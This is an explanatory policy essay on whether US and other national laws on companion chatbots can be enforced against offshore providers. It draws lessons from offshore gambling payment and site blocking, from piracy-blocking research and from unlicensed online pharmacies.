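# Can National Rules on Companion Chatbots Be Enforced Against Offshore Providers?

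## Companion chatbot rules and the argument that offshore services defeat them

A companion chatbot is an AI service that a company builds or markets to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship with the user. The user picks a ready-made persona or writes a new one, then talks with it by text or voice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described one app on which users had made millions of bots, some of them imitating parents, girlfriends or therapists, and noted that such services are popular with preteens and teenagers. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, James Steyer, who heads the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that three in four teenagers use AI companions.

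The companies present these bots as emotional support, and the California committee accepted that, at their best, the bots can ease loneliness or help users practise social skills. Legislators worry about sexual role-play with children, encouragement of self-harm, and dependence on a product that earns money from users' attention. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, warned of "poor social development and dire outcomes" for young people who turn to AI for friendship (WSHU, 2025).

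Many companion services operate from abroad. An offshore provider serves users in a country where it has no office, staff or assets that the regulator can reach. Whether a provider is offshore therefore depends on the regulator, so a San Francisco start-up with no presence in Britain is offshore for British regulators but local for California's attorney general.

### What the rules demand

California's early law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any AI system with a natural language interface that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable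 person could think otherwise, and must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243's provisions on minors were weak because they depended on what an operator "knows" about a user's age but didn't require it to find out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a replacement for those provisions on 10 September 2026. The new law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to CalMatters. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that it requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. Most of the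 law's duties begin on 1 July 2027.

Age assurance means verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age. California relies largely on the phone's operating system for this, which asks for an age when someone sets up an account and passes an age bracket to each app. A chatbot on the open web gets no such signal, so its operator must reasonably determine the user's age by other means. Under the state attorney general's proposed regulations, a user's own declaration would not be enough. Operators that admit children must assess risks before release, submit to independent audits and restrict the chatbot's long-term memory by default. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* adds liability for failing to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends. An operator that identifies minors and keeps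 them out avoids nearly all of these requirements, so exclusion is the cheapest way for small foreign companies to comply.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 28 October and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars operators from offering minors twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of emotion. It may not imply a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, offer personal opinions, encourage secrecy, or draw on personal matters that the child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. Together, these bans remove most of the features that distinguish a companion chatbot from other chatbots. The operator must also use approved age assurance before it turns the features on for anyone, so adults whose age has not been checked get the same restricted version as children.

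New York's definition is wider than California's. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, except bots limited to a narrow task and systems for a business's internal use. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called the prohibitions "broadly worded and somewhat undefined" in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained that children could lose access to tutoring and homework help under the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

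By LaCasse's count, twelve states had some form of consumer chatbot law by July 2026. The strictest proposal in Congress is the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, or GUARD Act. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously at the end of April 2026. Hawley's substitute text would require companies to freeze every existing companion account until its holder proved they were an adult, and to bar anyone the age check identified as a minor. It would set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation and leave stricter state laws in force.

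The House passed a separate child-safety package in late June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with Senate versions left its future unclear. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. When Hochul signed New York's law in late October, Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

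Australia's online safety codes require companion services to use age assurance and keep sexual and self-harm material from children. Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age assurance from services that give access to pornography, but it only partly covers chatbots. China issued national measures in 2026 for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional exchange, with extra duties when the user is a minor.

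The American rules, both enacted and proposed, cover companies wherever they are based. California defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. New York's attorney general may sue any person "within or outside the state", and the GUARD Act would cover anyone who offers a chatbot to the public. Collecting a penalty is harder than writing these provisions, because a New York judgment against a company with no assets or presence in the United States has little effect until a foreign court, a bank or an app store acts on it.

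### Who is on the other side

"Offshore" lumps together suppliers with very different reasons to obey.

Some foreign companies want to sell subscriptions to Americans or Australians, depend on the big app stores, and may hope for investors or a buyer. A regulator's letter is a business problem for such a company even if no court could seize its money, because an unresolved violation can scare off the app stores, investors or buyers it needs. The company is likely to comply, or to comply partly and dispute the rest.

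A small foreign firm may have only a few thousand users in a country and no plans there. Because age assurance and legal advice cost money, the obvious response is geo-blocking, which means refusing users whose internet address appears to be in that country. If a rule is meant to keep children away from an unsafe product, geo-blocking achieves this as well as compliance would, at least until the users find a replacement. Providers nevertheless sometimes cite such withdrawals as proof that a rule has failed.

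Some firms are structured to avoid enforcement, with a shell company in one place, servers in another and undisclosed owners. New York's drafters anticipated such firms. Their definition of an operator includes affiliates and beneficial owners, and a court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. This helps if at least one affiliate or owner is within reach, but if all of them are abroad or anonymous, there is no one to enforce the clause against.

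Finally, there may be no provider at all. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight AI model and run it on their own hardware, so a teenager with a capable computer can give one a name and a personality. Californian and New York law both place their duties on whoever provides the chatbot to a user. In this case nobody provides it, and no company receives the messages, holds an account or takes a payment.

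### The intermediaries in between

Unless the user runs the model themselves, a companion service reaches a child through other companies, many of them large and with a lot to lose in the regulator's country. Such an intermediary is a chokepoint if the service depends on it and a regulator can reach it.

- Card networks, banks and payment processors control whether the service can charge its users.
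- App stores control whether someone can find, install and update the app on a phone.
- Operating systems control what an app learns about the age of the account holder.
- Search engines control whether a person looking for an AI girlfriend or boyfriend sees the service in the results.
- Advertising networks and social media platforms control whether the service can buy the attention of new users.
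- Internet providers control whether their customers' connections reach the site. When they refuse to connect customers to a listed site, under an order or at a regulator's request, the practice is site blocking.
- Hosting companies and domain registrars control whether the site stays online at its address for anyone, anywhere.
- Model suppliers control whether the service can generate replies, if it rents its model from another company.

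Britain's business disruption measures are court orders that make payment firms, advertisers, app stores or internet providers withdraw from a service that breaks the Online Safety Act.

A determined user can get around some chokepoints but not others. A VPN, or virtual private network, makes a user appear to be connecting from another place, which defeats geo-blocking and usually site blocking, but it can't restore a provider's cancelled merchant account. Payment and app store measures, however, don't work against a free service with no app, because it has no merchant account to cancel and no app store listing to remove.

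### The fatalist argument

The fatalist argument is that national rules on online services fail or backfire because providers and users can escape them. Companion chatbots lend it support because a developer can build one from a downloaded model and a web page, without the video library that a pornography site needs or the many users that a social network needs. The strongest version of the argument consists of four claims, each of which evidence could refute.

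1. Regulators cannot punish firms without local assets. A fine works on a company that has something in the country to lose. The claim fails if such firms pay, change their product or leave when a regulator pursues them.
2. Blocked services return under new names. A mirror site, which is a copy of a blocked site at a new address, costs its owner very little. Reappearance alone does not settle the matter, though. The test is how much of the old audience finds the new address, and how quickly.
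3. Users move to services that ignore the rule. This is displacement. A fall in visits to compliant services is weak evidence of it, because some of those visitors may have stopped altogether or may be using the same service through a VPN. The stronger evidence is a matching rise at services that do not comply.
4. Those who move end up worse off than with no rule. The comparison here is easy to get wrong. An offshore chatbot may be far worse than a compliant one and still be no worse than what the child was using before the law.

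The claims about firms and mirror sites support the argument that the rules are futile, because officials spend money and nothing changes. The argument that the rules backfire needs both of the claims about users. If children move to services that are only as bad as the old ones, the law has wasted effort but hasn't harmed them.

The argument that offshore services defeat national rules may fit companion chatbots less well than other online products, because users who leave a companion lose a character that remembers months of conversation, far more than they would give up by leaving a pornography site. Attachment to the character could keep users on a service that adds an age check. It could also send them looking for a copy elsewhere once the service has removed the traits they liked, which is roughly what New York requires for minors.

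Experts at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics make the most direct case for displacement in chatbots in Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025). They note that American state laws and Britain's act led some pornography users to VPNs and others to sites that ignored the rules. They argue that chatbot restrictions could likewise push children towards offshore providers or models that run on a home computer, and so towards "products with the least protection". They present this as a possibility, inferred from what happened with pornography, and they were writing in September 2025, before California had signed SB 243.

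They do not conclude that governments should give up. They consider separate chatbots for children and adults, a single chatbot whose filters depend on the user's verified age, and a system in which providers test their models and publish how they reduce foreseeable harm. They think a mixture of parental controls, developer safeguards and age assurance is most likely. They also see a drawback in each option. For example, a children's version that teenagers find inferior may itself push them to other services.

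In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes bans and universal age checks, mainly because of privacy, free speech and the loss of round-the-clock support for lonely children. Its point about evasion is narrower than the NYU group's. It says children often get around bans and can beat a time limit with a second account or a parent's login. This supports the claim that users evade restrictions, but it isn't evidence that they move to offshore services or come to more harm there.

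ITIF wants Congress to require operating systems to offer a "child flag" that a parent can switch on once per device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it. ITIF also favours better parental controls, digital literacy lessons and industry standards. The flag resembles California's age signal, except that families can choose whether to use it and adults do not have to state an age. Like the laws ITIF criticises, the flag is weak against offshore providers, because a company that ignores an age-verification law can also ignore a flag unless the device or app store does the blocking. The NYU group's options also depend on providers cooperating. If offshore firms are beyond reach, the fatalist argument counts against nearly every proposal that puts a duty on the provider, including those its proponents prefer.

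The argument that offshore services defeat national rules is older than chatbots. *Law and Borders* (1996), by the American lawyers David Johnson and David Post, argued that the internet had cut the link between territory and law. In their view, a website is equally present everywhere, so no government has a better claim to rule it than any other. They expected border controls to fail and proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place that makes its own rules. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu replied in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments were already enforcing their laws online by putting pressure on businesses within their borders, such as local subsidiaries, banks, internet providers and search engines. One of their main examples was a French case from 2000, in which a court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was technically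 impossible, but experts told the court that the company could identify most French visitors by their internet addresses. Yahoo, which had a subsidiary in France, soon dropped the items. Goldsmith and Wu also argued that law seldom needs perfect obedience, because it works by making forbidden things more expensive and harder to get. But Yahoo was a large company with French assets, so the case is poor evidence that a country can enforce its rules against a firm with no assets there.

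### What would count as success

A companion chatbot rule is better judged by whether it reduces children's exposure to harm, compared with having no rule, than by whether it stops every child in the country from reaching an unsafe companion. No rule can meet the second standard, if only because open-weight models are available. Few alcohol or tobacco laws would pass an equivalent test. Gambling regulators use a related measure called channelisation, the share of a market's activity that takes place on licensed services. Even when that share is well below 100 per cent, most customers can still have some protection.

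A little algebra shows how much leakage a rule can tolerate. Let *h* be the average harm to a child from a companion service before the rule, *c* the harm from a service that complies, and *o* the harm from an offshore service that does not. If a share *m* of the children move offshore and the others stay, average harm falls as long as

*m* < (*h* − *c*) / (*o* − *c*).

Suppose that compliance halves the harm and that the offshore service is twice as harmful as the old one. The rule then reduces average harm as long as fewer than a third of the children move offshore. If the offshore service is five times as harmful, the limit drops to about 11 per cent. The limit is higher if some children give up companions altogether. If offshore services are no worse than what children used before, average harm cannot rise, however many children move.

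A small amount of leakage can cancel the benefit of a weak rule. If compliance removes only a tenth of the harm and the offshore alternative is twice as harmful as the old service, the rule breaks even when about 9 per cent of users move offshore. A stricter rule can still reduce total harm with more leakage, but it probably causes more as well, since it takes away more of what users came for. Harm from a chatbot has no agreed unit, so nobody can simply calculate the break-even point for a real rule.

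Average effects also don't show which teenagers switch to offshore services. Those most willing to look for an unrestricted companion may be the loneliest, or those already talking to one about self-harm. A rule that helps teenagers on average could still leave some of them worse off.

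## Offshore gambling: blocked payments in the United States, blocked sites in Australia

Governments have dealt with offshore gambling sites since the late 1990s, when casinos and bookmakers in places such as Antigua, Costa Rica and Gibraltar began taking online bets from countries where those bets were illegal. Most of these companies had no assets in those countries for a court to seize. The United States responded mainly by cutting off payments, while Australia mainly blocked the sites and did not legislate on payments until 2026. Payment problems hurt a casino more than they would hurt a companion chatbot service that only sells subscriptions, because a casino must also pay out winnings, and customers who cannot withdraw their money soon leave.

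### Blocking payments in the United States

Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act in 2006 as part of a bill on port security. The Act makes it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payment for a bet that other federal or state laws forbid. Gamblers commit no offence under it. Unusually, the Act also placed a duty on American banks, card networks and payment processors, whose only connection with gambling was handling the money.

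The Treasury and Federal Reserve set out this duty in a 2008 rule, which firms had to follow by June 2010. According to the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities*, a covered firm must have written procedures "reasonably designed to identify and block" payments for unlawful online gambling. In a card system, the duty applies to the network, the card issuer, the merchant's bank, and the processors that work for them. The Act, published on govinfo, also required the regulators to exempt payments that firms could not practically identify. The regulators exempted most of the banks that handle cheques and wire transfers, because those payments carry no label showing their purpose.

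When a merchant signs up to take cards, its bank assigns it a four-digit category code, which is included in every request to approve a payment. The code for betting is 7995, and another field shows whether the customer is ordering online. A card issuer can use the two together to refuse online gambling payments automatically, without knowing anything about the site. Some issuers did so before the law required it. Citibank, for example, agreed to refuse these payments in 2002 under pressure from New York's attorney general.

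The code is weak because it marks a payment as gambling without showing whether the gambling is legal. Banks would have known whom to refuse if they had an official list of unlawful operators, but the agencies rejected that idea as impractical and ineffective, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) explained, and relied on payment firms to vet their own customers. Many banks took the safe course and refused every payment coded 7995, even after New Jersey legalised online casinos in 2013. About a year after the launch, the state's regulator reported that fewer than half of attempted Visa payments to licensed sites were going through. The card networks eventually created separate codes for state-licensed gambling. The duty remains, and Nelson Mullins (2025), an American law firm, still advises banks and processors to screen new customers and monitor transactions for restricted payments.

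### Who left and who stayed

Companies listed on the London Stock Exchange left the American market almost immediately. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that ran the world's largest poker site and earned most of its revenue from Americans, stopped taking their bets on the day President George W. Bush signed the Act. Its shares had already lost more than half their value in a day. 888 Holdings also withdrew, and Sportingbet sold its American business for a dollar. These firms had few American assets, but they had shareholders and banks, and their directors wanted to travel. That summer American police had arrested the chief executive of one British-listed bookmaker and the chairman of another as they passed through American airports. In 2009 PartyGaming paid $105 million to settle with federal prosecutors over its business before 2006. This suggests that regulators can punish firms even without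 local assets.

The privately owned companies PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker kept their American customers, arguing that poker was a game of skill not covered by the Act. They took in many of the players PartyGaming had turned away, and PokerStars soon became the largest poker site in the world.

The poker companies still had to get deposits past the card codes. According to the federal indictment of 2011, their payment processors set up hundreds of fake online shops, claiming to sell goods such as jewellery and golf balls, and ran poker deposits through the shops' merchant accounts under the wrong codes. (Online drug sellers later used the same trick on card networks.) As banks caught on, the processors moved to electronic cheques from shell companies. Prosecutors alleged that the poker companies finally looked for banks that would knowingly process the money, and that a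 part-owner of SunFirst, a small bank in Utah, agreed to do so in return for a $10 million investment.

On 15 April 2011 prosecutors in Manhattan charged eleven people, including the founders of all three poker companies. The prosecutors also seized five domain names and froze about 75 bank accounts. PokerStars and Full Tilt stopped offering real-money games to Americans within days. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and its founder surrendered to American authorities in 2020.

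The important charge was bank fraud. Lawyers could argue for years over whether poker counted as gambling, but deceiving a bank about the purpose of a payment is a crime either way. The payment rule still let deposits through but, contrary to its critics' expectations, only for companies willing to commit a much more serious offence than the one they were accused of. Prosecuting them for it took more than four years and required informants inside the payment business and defendants rich enough to be worth pursuing.

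Players who had moved to the remaining sites fared worse, at least at two of them. In 2007 an insider at Absolute Poker cheated customers by looking at their cards. Prosecutors said Full Tilt owed players about $390 million in March 2011 and had about $60 million in the bank. Its American customers waited until 2014 for refunds, and Absolute Poker's waited until 2017. PartyGaming, the company the Act had driven out, published audited accounts. The American case therefore supports the claim that displacement can leave users worse off.

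### How much Americans still gamble offshore

Offshore casinos don't publish accounts for their American business, so estimates are rough. For 2005, the year before the Act, the consultancy Christiansen Capital Advisors estimated that gambling sites worldwide won about $12 billion from their customers, roughly half of it from Americans. By 2010 most card issuers were refusing gambling payments, yet Americans still provided about a quarter of the world's online poker revenue, or nearly $1 billion, according to an estimate by Ingo Fiedler and Ann-Christin Wilcke of the University of Hamburg, who tracked players at online poker tables. The indictments then removed the largest sites, and smaller ones took on some of their players.

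Recent estimates are much higher. In 2025 the American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos, estimated that illegal online casinos make $18.6 billion a year in revenue from Americans and illegal bookmakers about $5 billion. Yield Sec, a company that sells data on illegal gambling, estimated $67 billion for 2024 in a report for the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which wants stricter regulation. The two estimates cover roughly the same market but differ by a factor of almost three, so neither deserves much trust. But even the lower total is more than double the 2005 figure after adjusting for inflation.

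Much of the money now moves as cryptocurrency. A gambler buys coins on an ordinary exchange and sends them to the casino. The bank sees only a purchase from an exchange, and the transfer to the casino doesn't go through a card issuer or merchant's bank, so there is no category code to refuse. Yield Sec estimated, in figures the *Financial Times* reported in 2025, that cryptocurrency casinos won $81 billion worldwide in 2024, about five times as much as in 2022. Yield Sec also produced the high American estimate, and this figure may be too high as well, but cryptocurrency gambling has clearly grown.

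The estimates show that payment blocking did not make offshore gambling rare. The Act may still have had a lasting effect. Online gambling grew everywhere over those twenty years, and nobody knows how much Americans would have lost offshore if their cards had worked.

Offshore companies also respond to pressure that looks weak. In May 2024, Michigan's gambling regulator sent a cease-and-desist letter to the operator of Bovada, a casino and betting site based in Curaçao. Bovada stopped serving Michigan, and within the year it had left more than a dozen states.

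### Blocking sites in Australia

Australia's Interactive Gambling Act 2001 allows licensed companies to take online bets on sport and racing but bans online casinos, slot machines and poker for customers in Australia, whoever runs them. Amendments in 2017 gave new enforcement powers to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator.

WinSpirit, an online casino, is a typical target. A case against such a site often begins when a customer complains, perhaps because the casino has refused to pay out. Most complaints lead no further. The Drop's *ACMA BLOCKS MORE ILLEGAL GAMBLING SITES* reported that in one quarter ACMA assessed 292 of 330 complaints and enquiries and opened 20 investigations, covering 24 sites. Investigators must establish that the site offers a prohibited game and that people in Australia can play it. ACMA may then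 send the operator a formal warning, as it did ten times that quarter. Some operators leave the Australian market after a warning.

If the operator stays, ACMA can ask internet providers to block the site under section 313 of the Telecommunications Act 1997 (Winston, 2026, *The ACMA blocks 8 new illegal online gambling websites*). No judge is involved, whereas Britain's blocking orders come from a court. Under guidelines described when the scheme began, ACMA's chair, deputy chair or a senior executive must approve each block, and each request expires after a set time (OzSpeedTest, *ACMA to use s313 to block illegal offshore gambling sites*).

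WinSpirit's block also shows why one request is rarely enough. ACMA's *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked* (2025) listed four addresses for it in a single batch, all using the same name with a hyphen, a digit or a different ending. They look like mirror sites, which a casino can register for a few dollars each but which take up an ACMA investigator's time.

The official totals have climbed quickly. ACMA's *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked* (2026), from July, counted 1,774 gambling and affiliate sites blocked since November 2019, and more than 230 services that had left Australia since 2017. (An affiliate site earns commission by sending visitors to casinos.) These two totals have moved very differently over time:

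- Before the first block in November 2019, more than 65 companies had already left.
- By May 2022, ACMA (2022) had blocked 481 sites, and more than 160 services had left.
- By December 2023, ACMA had blocked 893, and 220 had left.
- Between then and July 2026, blocks almost doubled, while departures rose by only about ten.

The most likely explanation is that the companies with something to lose left early, some before any blocking began. Those that remain treat blocks as a routine part of doing business. Part of the recent growth in blocks is probably the same casinos returning under new names, so the total reflects ACMA's effort but is a poor measure of how much of the illegal market it has removed.

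Traffic figures are somewhat better evidence of what users do. ACMA recorded a 95 per cent fall in visits to the ten most popular sites it had blocked by June 2021, according to iGaming Capital's *Australian regulator issues blocking orders against affiliates masquerading as reviewers*. A fall that large means the blocks were working at those addresses, but it doesn't show how many visitors had moved to a mirror site or another casino.

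The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic research body, estimated that Australians lost about A$790 million to online casinos and poker sites in 2008, nearly all of it offshore. A 2015 government review of offshore betting, which excluded casino games, could only estimate spending at between A$64 million and A$400 million a year. The most prominent recent estimate, covering both betting and casino games, is nearly A$4 billion a year, or more than a third of all online gambling by Australians. The consultancy H2 Gambling Capital produced it for Responsible Wagering Australia, which represents licensed bookmakers. Those bookmakers were then fighting new advertising restrictions, and the size of the offshore market was one of their main arguments, so the estimate needs some discounting. But offshore gambling could have shrunk since 2008 only if the estimate were far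 too high.

### Working on the casinos' suppliers

In an October 2025 report, ACMA (2025) said that it is more effective for a hosting company or domain registrar to remove a site than for internet providers to block it, because removal also stops people who use a VPN. Most of the hosts, registrars and social media companies that ACMA contacted acted on its reports. Google also agreed to remove certain blocked gambling services from its Australian search results.

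ACMA's most interesting experiment was an attempt to reduce the supply of games to illegal casinos. Online casinos rent most of their slot machines and card tables from specialist software companies, many of which hold licences in countries where they want to protect their reputations. ACMA picked one operator with many illegal sites and wrote to 63 companies whose games appeared on one of them, warning that they could share liability. Twenty-seven replied that they were acting to keep their games out of countries like Australia, and another seven removed or geo-blocked theirs. Together these were just over half of the companies, and they included some based abroad. If they follow through, Australians can still open the casino but will find fewer games that work. It is not known how many players gave up as a result, and the operator could replace the lost games with others from less scrupulous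 suppliers.

Fines have mostly worked against people inside Australia. In July 2026 the Federal Court ordered A$24.24 million in penalties over illegal online poker, according to ACMA's *Federal Court sets $24 million in penalties for illegal online gambling services* (2026). Nearly all of it fell on an Australian company, Brisbane Poker, and one man, Rhys Edward Jones. For foreign operators, ACMA has had to use other forms of pressure, such as contacting regulators in their home countries and having the operators' directors added to a border watch list.

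ACMA noticed a sharp rise in casinos taking deposits through PayID, a service for sending money between Australian bank accounts. An offshore casino can use PayID only through someone with an account in Australia. ACMA began sharing information with banks and AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, and in August 2026 parliament went further. From 1 January 2027, banks, digital wallets and other payment firms must take "reasonably practicable steps" to stop money reaching illegal gambling services (Evans, 2026, *Australia introduces new guidance to cut off payments to illegal gambling sites*). This rule is roughly similar to the one the United States adopted twenty years earlier, but cryptocurrency now offers a way round it.

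### How site blocking works

An internet provider can block a site at several points in a connection. InternetNZ's *The Limits of Internet Blocking* is a useful guide to the methods, though InternetNZ, which manages New Zealand's internet domain, opposes blocking in all but a few cases.

Internet providers usually block a site by changing the result of its domain-name lookup. To reach a website, a browser asks a lookup service, called a DNS resolver, to turn the site's name into a numerical address. Most people use their internet provider's resolver without knowing it. The provider can set that resolver to return no address for a blocked site, or to return the address of a page explaining the block. This method is cheap and affects only the listed name, but it also blocks any lawful content under that name.

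An internet provider can instead refuse to carry traffic to a site's numerical address. Users can't get around this by changing their resolver, but the site can move to a new address in minutes, and thousands of unrelated sites may share the old one. In 2013, Australia's corporate regulator accidentally cut off 250,000 other sites while trying to block some fraudulent ones, as OzSpeedTest recalled when ACMA's scheme began.

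The third method is to inspect the traffic. Filters used to read the full address of each page, but encryption now hides it. According to Google figures cited by InternetNZ, more than 95 per cent of pages loaded in Chrome in 2024 were encrypted. An internet provider can often still read the site's name, because browsers have traditionally sent it unencrypted at the start of a connection, but a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name too. Inspecting everyone's traffic is also expensive, slows the network and amounts to surveillance of every customer.

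The ways to get round a block differ in what the user has to do. A VPN defeats all three blocking methods, but the user has to install it and usually pay for a good one. Switching to an outside resolver defeats lookup blocking and takes a few minutes in a phone's settings. A mirror site requires no technical skill, because the user only needs the new address, which a casino can email to every registered customer. A companion app that has its users' email addresses could do the same.

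Courts have begun to extend blocking to the outside resolvers. In a piracy case brought by the sports broadcaster beIN, a French court ordered Quad9, a free resolver run by a Swiss non-profit foundation, to stop resolving a list of domain names for users in France. Quad9 called the order technically unfeasible and contrary to its mission. Jackson (2026) reported in *DNS provider Quad9 declines French court order to block sites* that Quad9 withdrew from France on 24 November 2026. Cisco's resolver, OpenDNS, had left France in 2024 after a similar order.

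French viewers of pirated football lost one way around the blocks, which is part of what beIN wanted. But everyone else in France who relied on Quad9 lost a service that protects them from malicious sites, and any user can switch to another resolver that no court order yet covers. Quad9's refusal also shows a limit of pressure through intermediaries. A company will comply if it values the national market more than it objects to the order, but a free service like Quad9 earns nothing from French users.

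### One blocked site or fifty-three

Blocking may achieve little if users turn to mirror sites, VPNs and outside resolvers, which are easy to find. The best evidence on whether ordinary users do so comes from copyright. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) covers three rounds of court-ordered blocks in Britain. The courts ordered blocks on The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, in 2012, another 19 video sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. The six internet providers under orders had 98 per cent of the market.

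The researchers used records from a company that pays volunteers to let it track their computers. For 2014 they had monthly data on 24,620 people over seven months. For the two earlier rounds they had only totals for ten groups of users, so those results are less precise. Everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no control group and instead compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely visited them and hardly noticed the change. If heavy users changed their behaviour more than light users, the blocks were probably the cause.

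Each time sites were blocked, visits to them fell by at least 80 per cent. Users' responses depended on how many sites were blocked. The figures below show the change in a user's visits for each extra monthly visit they had made to the blocked sites beforehand.

| Visits to | One site (2012) | 19 sites (2013) | 53 sites (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid streaming services | no lasting change | up 1.3% | up 1.0% |
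| Other pirate sites | torrent sites up 0.2% | file-hosting sites down 1.4%, no fall at torrent sites | down 1.2% |
| VPN sites | up 1.1% | up 4.5% | no clear change |

After the single block, people went to other torrent sites or looked for a VPN. After the larger rounds of blocking, the people affected used paid streaming services 7 to 12 per cent more than they otherwise would have, and after the largest round they also used other pirate sites less. The researchers attribute this to the effort of finding a replacement. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but someone who loses most of the familiar ones has to find, learn and trust a new site that may be full of malware, so a paid service such as Netflix starts to seem easier.

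In the raw averages for 2014, the heaviest users, who had made more than 50 visits a month to the blocked sites, cut those visits from about 85 to 16. Their visits to other pirate sites fell from 179 to 62, while their visits to paid streaming services rose from one to three. Very few of the lost visits were replaced by legal viewing, and most disappeared from the data. A regulator who wants children to spend less time with an unsafe product would be pleased with that result, though film studios would be disappointed.

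There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. People who were unusually heavy users for three months tend to drift back towards the average whether or not sites are blocked. Use of the unblocked pirate sites was already falling faster among heavy users before November 2014, and Danaher and colleagues accept that they probably overstated that effect. The software tracked personal computers, so it would have missed anyone who switched to a phone. Two of the researchers run a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken money from the film studios' trade association. Later results have been weaker. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes research that found mixed effects on unblocked pirate sites and did not test whether the gains last, and TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* covers a study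 that found only a marginal rise in legal television viewing.

Still, the contrast between blocking one site and blocking many fits what happened in gambling. It suggests that a regulator who acts against only the best-known companion service will mostly send its users to the second best known. Companion users may differ from film pirates because switching to a rival would mean losing their character, whereas pirate sites all offer the same films. That should make rivals less attractive and a mirror site of the original more attractive.

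### Whether a legal alternative keeps users

Unlike the pirates Danaher studied, Australians who want to play online slots have no legal alternative, because Australia licenses no online casinos. This may partly explain why the offshore market persists. European countries that license online casinos offer a comparison. They track channelisation, which can be measured as the share of players or the share of money going to licensed operators.

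The Netherlands opened its online gambling market in 2021. In October 2024 it made licensed sites check whether customers could afford to deposit more than €700 a month, or €300 if they were under 24. In 2025 the Dutch gambling regulator estimated that more than nine in ten players used licensed sites, but that those sites received only about half of the money players lost. Fewer than a tenth of players lost the other half, on sites with no affordability checks, no deposit limits and no obligation to pay out. In Sweden, which licensed online casinos in 2019, the regulator estimated that licensed companies received a larger share, about 85 per cent, in 2024.

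A legal alternative keeps most people even when it is less generous than the illegal one. The difficulty is the Dutch heavy gamblers, the people the government wrote the deposit limits for. A companion chatbot rule could produce the same pattern, with most teenagers content with a restricted service and a small group spending many hours on an unrestricted one. Surveying only which services teenagers use would make the rule look successful, but measuring hours of use would reveal the problem, as the Dutch regulator's figures on money did.

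## Unlicensed online pharmacies: banks, card networks and search advertising

American law required banks to block payments to unlawful gambling sites but gave them no list of the sites. Researchers found a cheap way to compile such a list for unlicensed online pharmacies, which sell prescription drugs without a licence in the customer's country, usually without asking for a prescription. The researchers bought something from each pharmacy and asked the card issuer which bank had received the money. Brand owners and card networks soon began using test purchases to close the sellers' accounts. The researchers kept placing orders while this happened, so their work is one of the best records of how payment pressure affects an offshore trade.

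### From the advert to the envelope

Around 2010, most pharmacies advertised in spam belonged to affiliate programmes. Each programme designed the shops, took payments, arranged shipping and dealt with customers. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, brought in customers through spam or manipulated search results, typically for 30 to 40 per cent of each sale. A programme could lose an affiliate, or one of its many websites, and carry on with the rest.

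*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traces one order for Viagra. In October 2010 a network of hijacked computers sent out an email advertising the drug. The email linked to a shop whose domain name had been bought nine days earlier from a Russian registrar. A server in China supplied the shop's numerical address, and another in Brazil delivered its pages. The payment page came from Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India. The affiliate programme behind the shop was in Russia.

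In a card payment, the seller's bank takes responsibility for the seller. If a customer disputes a charge and the seller has vanished, the bank has to cover the loss, so it charges risky sellers high fees and holds back part of their revenue as security.

### Why a bank is harder to replace than a domain

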